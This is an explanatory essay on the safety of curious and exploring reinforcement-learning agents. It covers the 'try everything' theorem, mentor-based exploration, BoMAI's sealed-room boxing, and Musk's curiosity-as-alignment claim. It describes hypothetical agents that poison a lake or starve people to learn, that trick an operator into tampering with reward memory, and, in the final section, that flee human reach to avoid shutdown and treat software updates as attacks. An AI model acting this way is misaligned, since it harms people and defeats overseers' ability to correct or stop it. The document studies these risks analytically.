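Calculating what an experiment would reveal does no damage, but an agent that runs its own experiments may do a lot, because it has to run some of them before it knows whether they are safe. AIXI is less exposed to this danger than one might expect, because it tends to stop exploring early. Several researchers treated this early stopping as a defect and fixed it by making reward learners explore the way KL-KSA does. Three of them then proved that the modified agents will destroy or incapacitate themselves in environments where destruction remains possible.

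### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those with randomness. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report that Orseau refuted the conjecture.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that we can restate with levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives 0 before some step i and 1 from step i onward. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the right lever always giving 0, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to its rewards starting at step i, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, and so on. Each step's reward counts 10% less than the previous step's, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1.

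Pulling left forever is worth 0.5. If the agent tries the right lever once at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of finding that the lever pays, which is worth 1. Otherwise it loses the first step's reward, which carries a tenth of the total weight, and goes back to the left lever for 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45:

value of trying once = 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.45 = 0.5875

So the agent explores. Now suppose it tries the right lever at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100 and leaves a probability of 1/103 that the lever will ever pay. Even if we generously assume that in this case one more try would bring full reward at once, we get:

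value of trying again < 1/103 × 1 + 102/103 × 0.45 = 0.455 (approximately)

This is less than 0.5, so the agent pulls left. It learns nothing about the right lever, so the calculation gives the same result at every later step. If the right lever starts giving reward at step 101, the agent gets half the available reward forever. By the same bound, even a failure at step 10 would have ended its exploration.

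### Exploring the way KL-KSA does

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, is AIXI with bursts of knowledge-seeking. Before acting, according to Aslanides and colleagues, the agent calculates the most information it could expect to gain. If that exceeds a threshold, it ignores reward and behaves as KL-KSA for a while. Otherwise, it behaves as AIXI. The threshold falls toward zero over time.

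Each burst lasts for one effective horizon, which Leike defines as the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the future's weight. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, a burst might last 44 steps, which contain 99% of the weight.

In the lever example, BayesExp keeps returning to the right lever. The longer it goes without pulling that lever, the more likely it becomes that the lever has started giving reward since the last pull, up to a limit set by the agent's remaining belief that it ever will. The expected information from a pull therefore levels off at a small positive amount. The threshold eventually falls below that amount, so BayesExp pulls the lever again.

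If the agent starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the bursts become rarer and its average performance approaches the best possible. This makes BayesExp weakly asymptotically optimal. It doesn't meet the stronger standard because it neglects reward for a whole effective horizon in each burst.

Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, study a version that explores more selectively, for a finite list of environments. It considers only plans that would be optimal in some environment it still finds plausible, or optimal under its overall beliefs. The agent carries out one of these plans if an environment's prediction for it differs enough from the prediction under the agent's overall beliefs. They prove that, with high probability, the number of steps at which this agent does noticeably worse than it could stays within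 a limit that grows only slightly faster than the number of environments.

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, meets the stronger standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, have it consider "expeditions" of every length, each of which is the plan that KL-KSA would choose for that number of steps. At each step, Inq takes the action that a given expedition calls for with a probability proportional to the information it expected from that expedition at the start, up to a cap. For an expedition of m steps the cap is:

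1 / (m² · (m + 1))

At each step, the probability that Inq chooses a given expedition is at most 1/2 if the expedition lasts one step, 1/12 if it lasts two and 1/36 if it lasts three. Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, so to complete a three-step one it has to choose it three times in a row, which has a probability of at most (1/36)³, or about 1 in 47,000. Long expeditions are very rare, but they remain possible as long as they offer information.

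The randomness is essential because Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class. An agent that explores at random can still explore infinitely often as its probability of exploring shrinks toward zero, for example if that probability is 1/t at step t.

Inq also needs a bounded effective horizon and a prior with finite entropy. Its designers get such a prior by giving slightly less weight to long programs than the universal prior does. An agent that weights the reward at step t by 1/t² doesn't have a bounded horizon, because its horizon grows with age. At step 1,000, it has to look about 99,000 steps ahead to cover 99% of the future's weight. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent of that kind could have the guarantee.

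Inq was tested in Aslanides's grid mazes against BayesExp and an agent that uses Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random, according to its current weights, and acts for a while as though that environment were the true one. The three agents did about equally well in mazes of 10 by 10 tiles, but Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling in mazes of 20 by 20. Nothing in these mazes could harm an agent, so it lost only time by exploring.

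### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

Cohen and the same two colleagues then asked what these agents would do in a dangerous environment. They proved that, under one assumption about the environment, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event can be almost anything that might be true of the agent's whole history, such as "the agent is destroyed". An event is accessible if the agent keeps encountering, forever, a recognizable situation in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For example, a robot might pass an open stairwell every day, and driving forward for three steps might have a 1% chance of destroying it. The robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. If it never stops trying, it will eventually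 be destroyed unless someone blocks the stairwell.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They note that mental hospitals treat even a pen as a possible means of self-destruction, so an agent with no such means would have lost most of its ordinary abilities. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which can't destroy itself but isn't impaired by that. Designers who need an agent only for a narrow task might be satisfied with an incapacitated one.

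The theorem also applies to the agent's surroundings, because it covers every event that the agent remains able to cause. If the robot could start a fire in the laboratory, then either the laboratory burns or something permanently removes the robot's ability to burn it. But the theorem doesn't predict that every possible disaster will happen. An early accident, such as a fall down the stairs, may destroy the robot before it harms anyone else.

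Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents such as BayesExp. This version requires the dangerous situation to recur at a positive fraction of all steps.

Researchers already knew that stronger guarantees were impossible in worlds with traps. One common guarantee limits regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than if it had acted optimally from the start. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove such a guarantee for Thompson sampling in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, but only by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Much other work assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent will eventually get from any state to any other whatever it does. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, since the agent only has to do well from wherever it ends up. Surprisingly, even this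 weaker guarantee dooms the agent.

### Why the agent has to try everything

The theorem rests on what Cohen and colleagues call the "Try Everything" lemma. By this lemma, if a recognizable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often follow any given computable plan from that situation, for any given number of steps.

To see why, suppose the robot has driven toward the stairwell four times, earns an average reward of 0.5, and will never drive there again. Now imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the robot drives toward the stairwell a fifth time, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step forever.

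The robot's history is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the imagined environment it keeps earning 0.5 when one more attempt would bring it 1 forever, so its value never approaches the optimum. But a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must approach the optimum in every computable environment, and the imagined one is computable if the real one is. The robot must therefore make the fifth attempt, and the same argument applies to the sixth and every later attempt.

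The argument extends to plans of several steps by induction. The agent tries the first step infinitely often, by the reasoning just given. Each time, it is one step away from completing the first two, and an environment could reward completing both instead. So it completes the first two steps infinitely often and, by the same reasoning, the first three, and so on.

The robot has to test the imagined environment even if it gives that environment a weight of one in a trillion, because the guarantee covers every computable environment regardless of its weight. AIXI would ignore an environment that unlikely. One of the paper's three authors wondered as a child whether a jump from high enough would turn into flight. Someone who never jumps might be missing out on flying for life, so an agent that must eventually rule out such losses has to jump.

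The finite version of BayesExp tries only plans that would be optimal in some plausible environment, which protects it. This protection also disappears once the list of environments includes every computable one, because any plan is optimal in at least one of them.

The lemma requires that the agent isn't already close to the maximum reward. If the robot were earning 0.9999 and approaching 1, it would have little to gain from a reward of 1 forever. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that no course of action in the real environment brings a value approaching 1, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption. Rewards of 1 can still be frequent. For example, a reward that alternates between 1 and 0 satisfies the assumption, because the agent's prospects never come close to a reward of 1 at every step.

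A working delusion box violates the theorem's assumption that no heaven exists, because it can supply a reward of 1 forever. In principle, an asymptotically optimal agent could avoid the theorem's conclusion by finding the box, using it and no longer exploring. But Cohen and colleagues state that, even where a heaven exists, their results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq). BayesExp and Inq explore whenever they expect to learn enough, however high their reward is.

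The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues remark that, given their result, it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

### Knowledge-seekers need a separate argument

The lemma doesn't apply directly to KL-KSA, which doesn't seek out an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever. But we can make a similar argument with information in place of reward.

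Suppose KL-KSA has tried a plan four times, and consider an environment that is identical to the real one until the fifth attempt and then behaves differently. Until the agent makes that attempt, no observation can distinguish the two, so the ratio between their weights stays fixed. The weight of the real environment doesn't shrink to zero, so neither does the weight of the other one. A fifth attempt would tell them apart, so it always offers at least some fixed amount of expected information. As the agent keeps learning, the information it can expect from everything else shrinks toward zero. If it keeps getting the chance to make the fifth attempt, it will eventually do so, because no other option will offer more expected information.

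So KL-KSA also tries everything that fits within its horizon, for as long as it can. This agrees with what Cohen and colleagues report about BayesExp and Inq, whose exploration is based on KL-KSA's.

Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps, but this protection weakens as the agent learns. If a door has a 0.1% chance of leading to 1,000 bits of information and otherwise leads to a trap, the expected gain from going through it is about 1 bit. Once everything else within the agent's horizon offers less than that, the agent goes through and is almost certainly trapped. A complex world only postpones this, because even there the expected gain within the horizon shrinks toward zero.

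### An irreversible experiment

For KL-KSA, a trap is a state in which the agent can no longer learn. An experiment that ruins something for everyone else but leaves the agent free to observe is therefore not a trap.

Suppose KL-KSA is studying a lake that a fishing village depends on. It could pour in a chemical that would kill everything in the lake. The lake might die in any of eight equally likely ways, and the agent can find out which only by pouring in the chemical, so the experiment would yield 3 bits of information. After that, the agent could learn nothing more from the lake. It also has instruments elsewhere that will keep working whatever happens to the lake.

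On each day that the agent leaves the lake alone, it can watch the lake. It expects to gain 1 bit on the first day, 1/2 bit on the second, 1/3 bit on the third and so on, because later observations mostly refine earlier ones. Each day counts 10% less than the one before, so poisoning the lake tomorrow is worth 2.7 bits today.

| Day | Gain from watching that day | Poison the lake today | Watch today, poison it tomorrow |
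|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 3.7 bits |
| 2 | 0.5 bits | 3 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 3 | 0.33 bits | 3 bits | 3.03 bits |
| 4 | 0.25 bits | 3 bits | 2.95 bits |

The agent watches for three days and poisons the lake on the fourth, even though it could have learned far more by continuing to watch. The information from watching, 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + ..., grows without limit, but most of it would arrive so late that the agent gives it almost no weight.

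The agent waits only as long as a day of watching is worth more than the 0.3 bits it loses by delaying the experiment a day (10% of 3 bits). An agent that discounted each day by 1% would start poisoning the lake after about a month, once a day of watching was worth less than 0.03 bits. Without any discounting, it would finish studying the lake first. The agent eventually poisons the lake in all three cases, because waiting doesn't reduce the value of the experiment, while the agent gradually runs out of other things to learn from the lake.

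In this calculation, the village counts only as something else the agent could observe. The agent would poison the lake only to learn what would happen, not out of hostility to the villagers.

A safer experiment could delay the harm. If the agent could learn 2.5 of the 3 bits by testing the chemical on a tank of lake water, poisoning the lake would yield only the remaining 0.5 bits. The agent would wait until a day of watching the lake yielded less than 0.05 bits, which would take about 20 days instead of three. Designers could also give the agent a good simulation of the lake, but the real experiment would keep some value as long as the simulation left some doubt about the real lake.

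Designers could also forbid actions that the agent probably can't undo, one of several approaches to safe exploration that Cohen and colleagues list. That would protect the lake if the agent already knew the chemical was deadly. Otherwise, the agent would need some other way to find out which actions are irreversible.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. Their agent, Mentee, maximizes expected reward as AIXI does, but sometimes hands control to the mentor, who then chooses the actions while Mentee observes the results.

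Mentee has beliefs about its environment and about how the mentor behaves. At each step it calculates how much it expects to learn about both by following the mentor for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. Inq's calculation is almost the same, but it uses KL-KSA's plan, which may involve poisoning a lake, rather than the mentor's.

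Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of handing over control shrinks to zero, and that in the long run Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. They assume that Mentee's horizon is bounded, that its prior has finite entropy, and that the true environment and the mentor's true behavior are among the possibilities it considers.

Both results, like KL-KSA's, follow from the limit on what there is to learn. Mentee can't keep expecting a fixed amount of information from the mentor forever, so it hands over control less and less. Once it expects to learn almost nothing more, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's behavior would earn, so it would change its own plan if that plan earned less.

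The researchers tested Mentee in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. About a fifth of the tiles held deadly traps, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Other tiles, all at least five moves from the start, held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. The weak mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. It handed control to the mentor at about 6.7% of steps. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps, even though they initially considered each tile equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Inq and BayesExp ignore reward when they explore, and a Thompson sampling agent that picks an environment with no trap on a tile will walk onto that tile.

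Inq and BayesExp explored a maze with real traps, which the earlier mazes lacked. They followed KL-KSA's exploration rule, planned only six steps ahead, and did not avoid the traps. They had no way to recognize the traps in advance, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem that KL-KSA avoids traps, but it suggests that the theorem may be of little help to an agent that is new to its surroundings. Mentee had a mentor who knew every trap, but human mentors will rarely know that much.

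Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that Mentee's guarantees don't prevent it from destroying itself while maximizing reward. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's behavior, but it may draw a wrong conclusion about a situation it hasn't seen. In the lake example, Mentee wouldn't poison the lake to see what happened, but it might if it mistakenly believed that the chemical would bring a high reward.

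The mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is better if the mentor can recognize the danger, since it interferes less with an agent that is doing well. But they doubt that a mentor always could, because some long sequences of actions are dangerous in ways that people wouldn't recognize. People avoid these sequences only because they would never think of doing anything so complicated, so an agent that explores by copying people avoids them while exploring too.

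They compare the arrangement to raising a child. Until a child knows enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate, parents try to keep the child's world nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck.

### A sealed room

A mentor protects the world from an agent's curiosity, but Mentee could still deliberately cause harm to get reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* addresses both problems with BoMAI, or Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text, types replies and gives it rewards. BoMAI acts in episodes and tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. Before the door can open, the episode ends and its remaining rewards are set to 0.

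A separate human mentor explores for whole episodes at a time. The probability of such an episode is proportional to the information BoMAI expects from it, up to a maximum of 1. As with Mentee, this probability shrinks to zero, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's true behavior are among the possibilities BoMAI considers, which the paper calls the Prior Support assumption. The mentor's workload falls over time, so one mentor could in principle serve many copies of BoMAI.

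The room is meant to remove any reason for BoMAI to affect the outside world. BoMAI's actions can have an effect outside only after the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed. A plan to seize a power station or poison a lake therefore can't raise any reward that BoMAI is trying to maximize.

But BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it might get this wrong. It could come to believe that its reward is the number the computer's memory finally contains, and that it could trick the operator into having someone alter that memory after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits BoMAI's experience as well as the true one does.

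BoMAI's prior is meant to exclude such beliefs. BoMAI acts on the single most probable model of its environment, and the prior penalizes models for the memory they use during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's weight by a factor β, which is less than 1. If β is 1/2, a model that needs ten extra units gets about a thousandth of the weight. A model in which only the room matters can wait until the episode ends to update the outside world. If outside events determine the reward, the model also has to track them during the episode, so it should need more memory.

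The second assumption, Space Requirements, is that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one. Given this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The paper's evidence is indirect. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those built for larger environments used more memory. This makes the assumption plausible, but it doesn't test the relevant case, in which two models fit the same experience and differ only in what they count as the reward.

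The theorem also covers only what happens eventually, and gives no bound on how many episodes BoMAI might spend with a dangerous model first. An agent that gains nothing by affecting the outside world also has no reason to be careful with it. If the operator asked for a way to clear weeds from a lake, BoMAI would try to write an answer that earned a high reward before the door opened, regardless of what the answer later did to the fish.

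Neither Mentee nor BoMAI works as a design for a pure knowledge-seeker, because both use expected information to decide when to ask for help and reward to decide what to do the rest of the time. KL-KSA only explores, so if it left exploration to a mentor, it would take no actions of its own. Its designers could let it run only experiments that a person approves, but someone would then have to judge every experiment.

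## Whether a curious agent would keep people alive

An agent that nobody supervises might still protect people if it expected to learn more from them alive than dead. Elon Musk has proposed relying on this to make powerful AI safe. His AI company, xAI, describes its mission as understanding the universe.

In April 2023, Musk said that an AI with this goal would be unlikely to annihilate people because we are "an interesting part of the universe" (Roth, *Elon Musk claims to be working on 'TruthGPT'*). That July, he called a "maximally curious" and truthful AI probably the safest kind, arguing that humanity is more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of our solar system (Fortune, 2023). He also said that this is better than programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use (quoted in Scott Alexander, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*,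 Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

Musk still held this view in February 2026, when he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would find it "much less interesting to eliminate humanity than to see humanity grow and prosper". He said this was only probable, and that people would not be able to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. He had also allowed for a bad outcome in 2025, when he said AI would "most likely" be good for humanity but that he would want to be there to see it either way (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

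The argument that a curious agent would keep people alive is stronger than the comparison with asteroids suggests, because nobody could recreate humanity after destroying it and people use only a tiny share of the sun's energy. KL-KSA stays out of a cell where it would learn nothing, because it would lose what it could learn outside. If it killed everyone, it would likewise lose whatever it could still have learned from them. But this protects people only if they have information the agent lacks and never run out of it. It also requires that the agent learn more from people when they are free than when they are confined or dissected, and more than it could from any other use of the same matter.

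Orseau gives people no special place in the agent's goal, which is "to entirely explore its world in an optimal way". In the interview with Muehlhauser, he discussed how the agent would treat noise, traps and repetitive sources of information, but not how it would treat people.

### What people could teach the agent

People remember things that the agent could not learn elsewhere, which might give it a reason to keep them alive. But KL-KSA values information by the number of bits, regardless of whether we find it interesting.

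Suppose a diary has 20 pages, each recording whether it rained that day. If the agent treats each of the million or so possible diaries as a different environment, it gains 20 bits by reading this one. If its only hypothesis is that rain was as random as a coin toss, it gains nothing. The same is true of 20 pebbles on Mars, each lying with its light or its dark side up. KL-KSA therefore values the pebbles as much as the diary, although Musk told Patel that Mars is "kind of boring" because it is mostly rocks. The agent would prefer people only if it could collect more bits per step from them.

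Alexander similarly argues that if the most complex and unpredictable thing about us turned out to be how our fingerprints form, a curious AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and take no interest in our culture.

Much of what makes people hard to predict may also be noise. Suppose a woman drinks either tea or coffee each morning, choosing one of them 90% of the time, and the agent doesn't know which one she favors. This is the same case as the biased coin, which the table compares with the detuned television.

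| What the agent watches | Shannon agent, first look | Shannon agent, once it knows the odds | KL-KSA, first look | KL-KSA, once it knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's choice of drink | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| The detuned television | 8 bits | 8 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The Shannon agent never completely loses interest in the woman, but it would rather watch the television. If it could turn her into a second television, it would have no reason not to. Alexander makes a similar objection, writing that random noise is more complex than people and that an AI might want to replace us with it. He is right about the entropy-seeking agents but not about KL-KSA, although KL-KSA would lose interest in the woman once it knew her habits.

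### Free people, captives and recordings

Alexander objects that a scientist's curiosity about fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He suggests that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

The definition of KL-KSA supports this worry. Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that a certain man would share his food in a famine or hoard it. If he always has enough to eat, both hypotheses predict the same behavior, so the agent learns nothing about the question by watching him, but it would gain 1 bit of information by starving him. KL-KSA seeks to learn what would follow from every plan within its horizon, including plans to starve people.

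A curious agent might not need to cause a famine to learn about one, because it could read the many accounts people have written. It would need some free people, because captives don't behave as people do in a working society. When Patel pointed out that humans haven't helped chimpanzees spread, Musk replied that we have set up protected zones for them. But we also keep chimpanzees in zoos, and a curious agent might see reasons to protect some people and confine others.

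The agent also wouldn't need everyone. Suppose it wants to know what fraction of people would share their food and initially considers every fraction equally likely. Testing a thousand people would give it about 4.4 bits of information, and testing another thousand would add only about half a bit. A large population may be worth keeping for other reasons, since it produces things that a small one can't, such as big cities and new sciences. But an agent that valued humanity as a whole could still sacrifice thousands of people and lose almost no knowledge.

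A curious agent might also prefer recordings to living people. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations that use few resources. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that valued us as historical relics might keep our brains in storage, or only a file describing how our atoms were arranged. A scan is a poor substitute if the agent can't work out from it what the person would do next, so the agent has less need for the living person as it gets better at simulation.

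The agent also has to discover that people are informative before it does anything irreversible. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *curiosity as a solution to agi alignment*, agrees that an agent seeking to learn quickly would be interested in living things, but warns that it might be curious about what happens when it pokes us, or "may not realize we're interesting until after it's already destroyed us". KL-KSA acts on the information it expects to gain, so it would protect people only if its beliefs already implied that it could learn a lot from them.

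### Other uses for the same matter

Patel objected that people may be less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would yield very few extra robots, all identical, and that the AI would lose the information associated with humanity. This is his best argument, because even if robots are more interesting than people on the whole, a few more copies of the same robot may be less interesting than the only human civilization.

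But the robots need not be identical. Patel suggested a million different varieties, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), asks why an AI that cared about variety would not vary its robots. Mowshowitz adds that Musk compares people only with trivial alternatives such as rocks, whereas a maximizer compares them with the best alternative it can find. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect that an AI that wanted fascinating minds to study would build better ones than ours.

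KL-KSA would learn less from minds it designed than from people, because it would already know what it had built and, with unlimited computing power, could predict how those minds would behave. But it did not make stars or the insides of planets either, so it could also learn from them. If building a larger telescope or particle detector required people's land and electricity, the agent would compare the information it expected from the instrument with the information it expected from those people.

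### When there is little left to learn

Suppose the agent can either leave a city its electricity or permanently divert it to a detector. The people in the city would yield 100 bits in the first year, 50 in the second, 33 in the third and so on. The detector would yield 20 bits every year. The city's yield falls to 20 bits in the fifth year and about 17 in the sixth, so the agent diverts the power by the sixth year. Its discount rate makes no difference, because waiting another year only replaces that year's bits from the detector with that year's bits from the city. If the detector yielded only 1 bit a year, the city would keep its power for about a century.

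Alexander gives a real example of this pattern. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to testing how long rats struggle before drowning.

An agent with unlimited computing power would eventually run out of information to gain from humanity, even though humanity keeps changing. Every environment the agent considers is a program, and the program that describes the world also describes future children and inventions. Once the agent can predict as well as that program does, it can calculate everything about our future except chance events, which it treats as noise. Musk told Patel that a curious AI would want to know "where will humanity go?", but that would no longer hold for an agent that can make these predictions.

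A real agent couldn't do this calculation. Finzi and colleagues found with their rows of cells that an observer with limited computing power can keep learning from a process that involves no chance. People could therefore interest a real agent for much longer. But this protection weakens as the agent's computing power grows, so it is least reliable for the superintelligent systems that Musk wants it to restrain.

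Orseau expected KL-KSA to leave a source of information for a while and return to it later, which gives the agent some reason to keep people available. But under KL-KSA's definition, the information it can expect within its horizon shrinks toward zero, so this reason also fades. An agent that had lost interest in people would not necessarily kill them, but it would have no reason to protect them from its other projects.

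### Choosing the right kind of curiosity

Some objections apply only to agents that value certainty, such as the prediction-seeker. Mowshowitz writes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and destroys the solar system because it can be completely certain about empty space. KL-KSA would have no reason to follow either plan, because it could learn little from an empty solar system.

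They still matter because nobody knows how to give a real AI one of these goals instead of another. Alexander argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards some behavior and punishes the rest, can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behavior during training. An AI that explores lost cities and icy moons might value information gain, certainty or noise. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that ordinary human curiosity is no easier to specify than human values. We care far more about gossip than about the electrons in a carbon atom, and no simple formula captures that preference. An AI that shared it might also keep poverty and disease going, since people find conflict more interesting than harmony.

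Yudkowsky and Soares give Grok as an example in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. After xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that xAI could not reliably control what Grok wrote, but it does not show how an AI that really sought truth would treat people. On that question, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

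*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* also gives a reason to doubt that an AI would value knowledge for its own sake. An AI can estimate how useful information would be for its other goals and investigate only when the benefit justifies the effort. Such an AI would study people only as long as doing so served those goals. Soares argues similarly in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. One commenter there replied that powerful AIs will probably have curiosity drives by default, because these drives help a system improve during training. Another thought powerful AIs might not need such drives, since a large group of robots could explore by each acting on a different hypothesis and then pooling their results. The dispute doesn't affect KL-KSA, whose designers define it to value information, but it matters to anyone who hopes that an AI will become curious by itself.

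Alexander's last objection is that an AI built with curiosity as its goal would have no reason to obey if Musk decided the goal was a mistake and told it to stop. If Musk instead built an AI that followed orders, he could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. Alexander still calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the only safeguard.

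### When the survival agent needs people

Musk also told Patel that an AI has to exist to understand the universe. The survival agent values only its own existence, so it has no interest in people as a source of knowledge, but it may need them to repair its hardware and supply its electricity.

Suppose the agent's horizon is 100 steps. Its machine has a 1% chance of failing at each step, which repairs reduce to 0.1%. People who can reach the machine also have a 0.3% chance per step of switching it off or changing its code.

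| Who repairs the machine | Can people reach it? | Total risk per step | Expected steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | 1% | 63 |
| People | Yes | 0.4% | 82 |
| Robots | Yes | 0.4% | 82 |
| Robots | No | 0.1% | 95 |

If the agent has no robots to do repairs, it does better by keeping people alive, even though they might switch it off. Once it has robots that do the repairs as well as people do, people are only a threat, and it would accept up to about a 14% risk of immediate destruction to get out of their reach. With a horizon of 10,000 steps, that rises to about 75%.

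*A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* gives a similar example, in which an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. The survival agent has the same incentive to replace the mechanics who maintain it.

The agent could get out of people's reach without killing them. It could hide, lock the door or move somewhere remote, and it would choose whichever option it thought safest. Fighting a war against people would probably be riskier than hiding from them. But a survival agent that has started to hide gains nothing by helping anyone, and it would treat even a well-meant software update as an attack.
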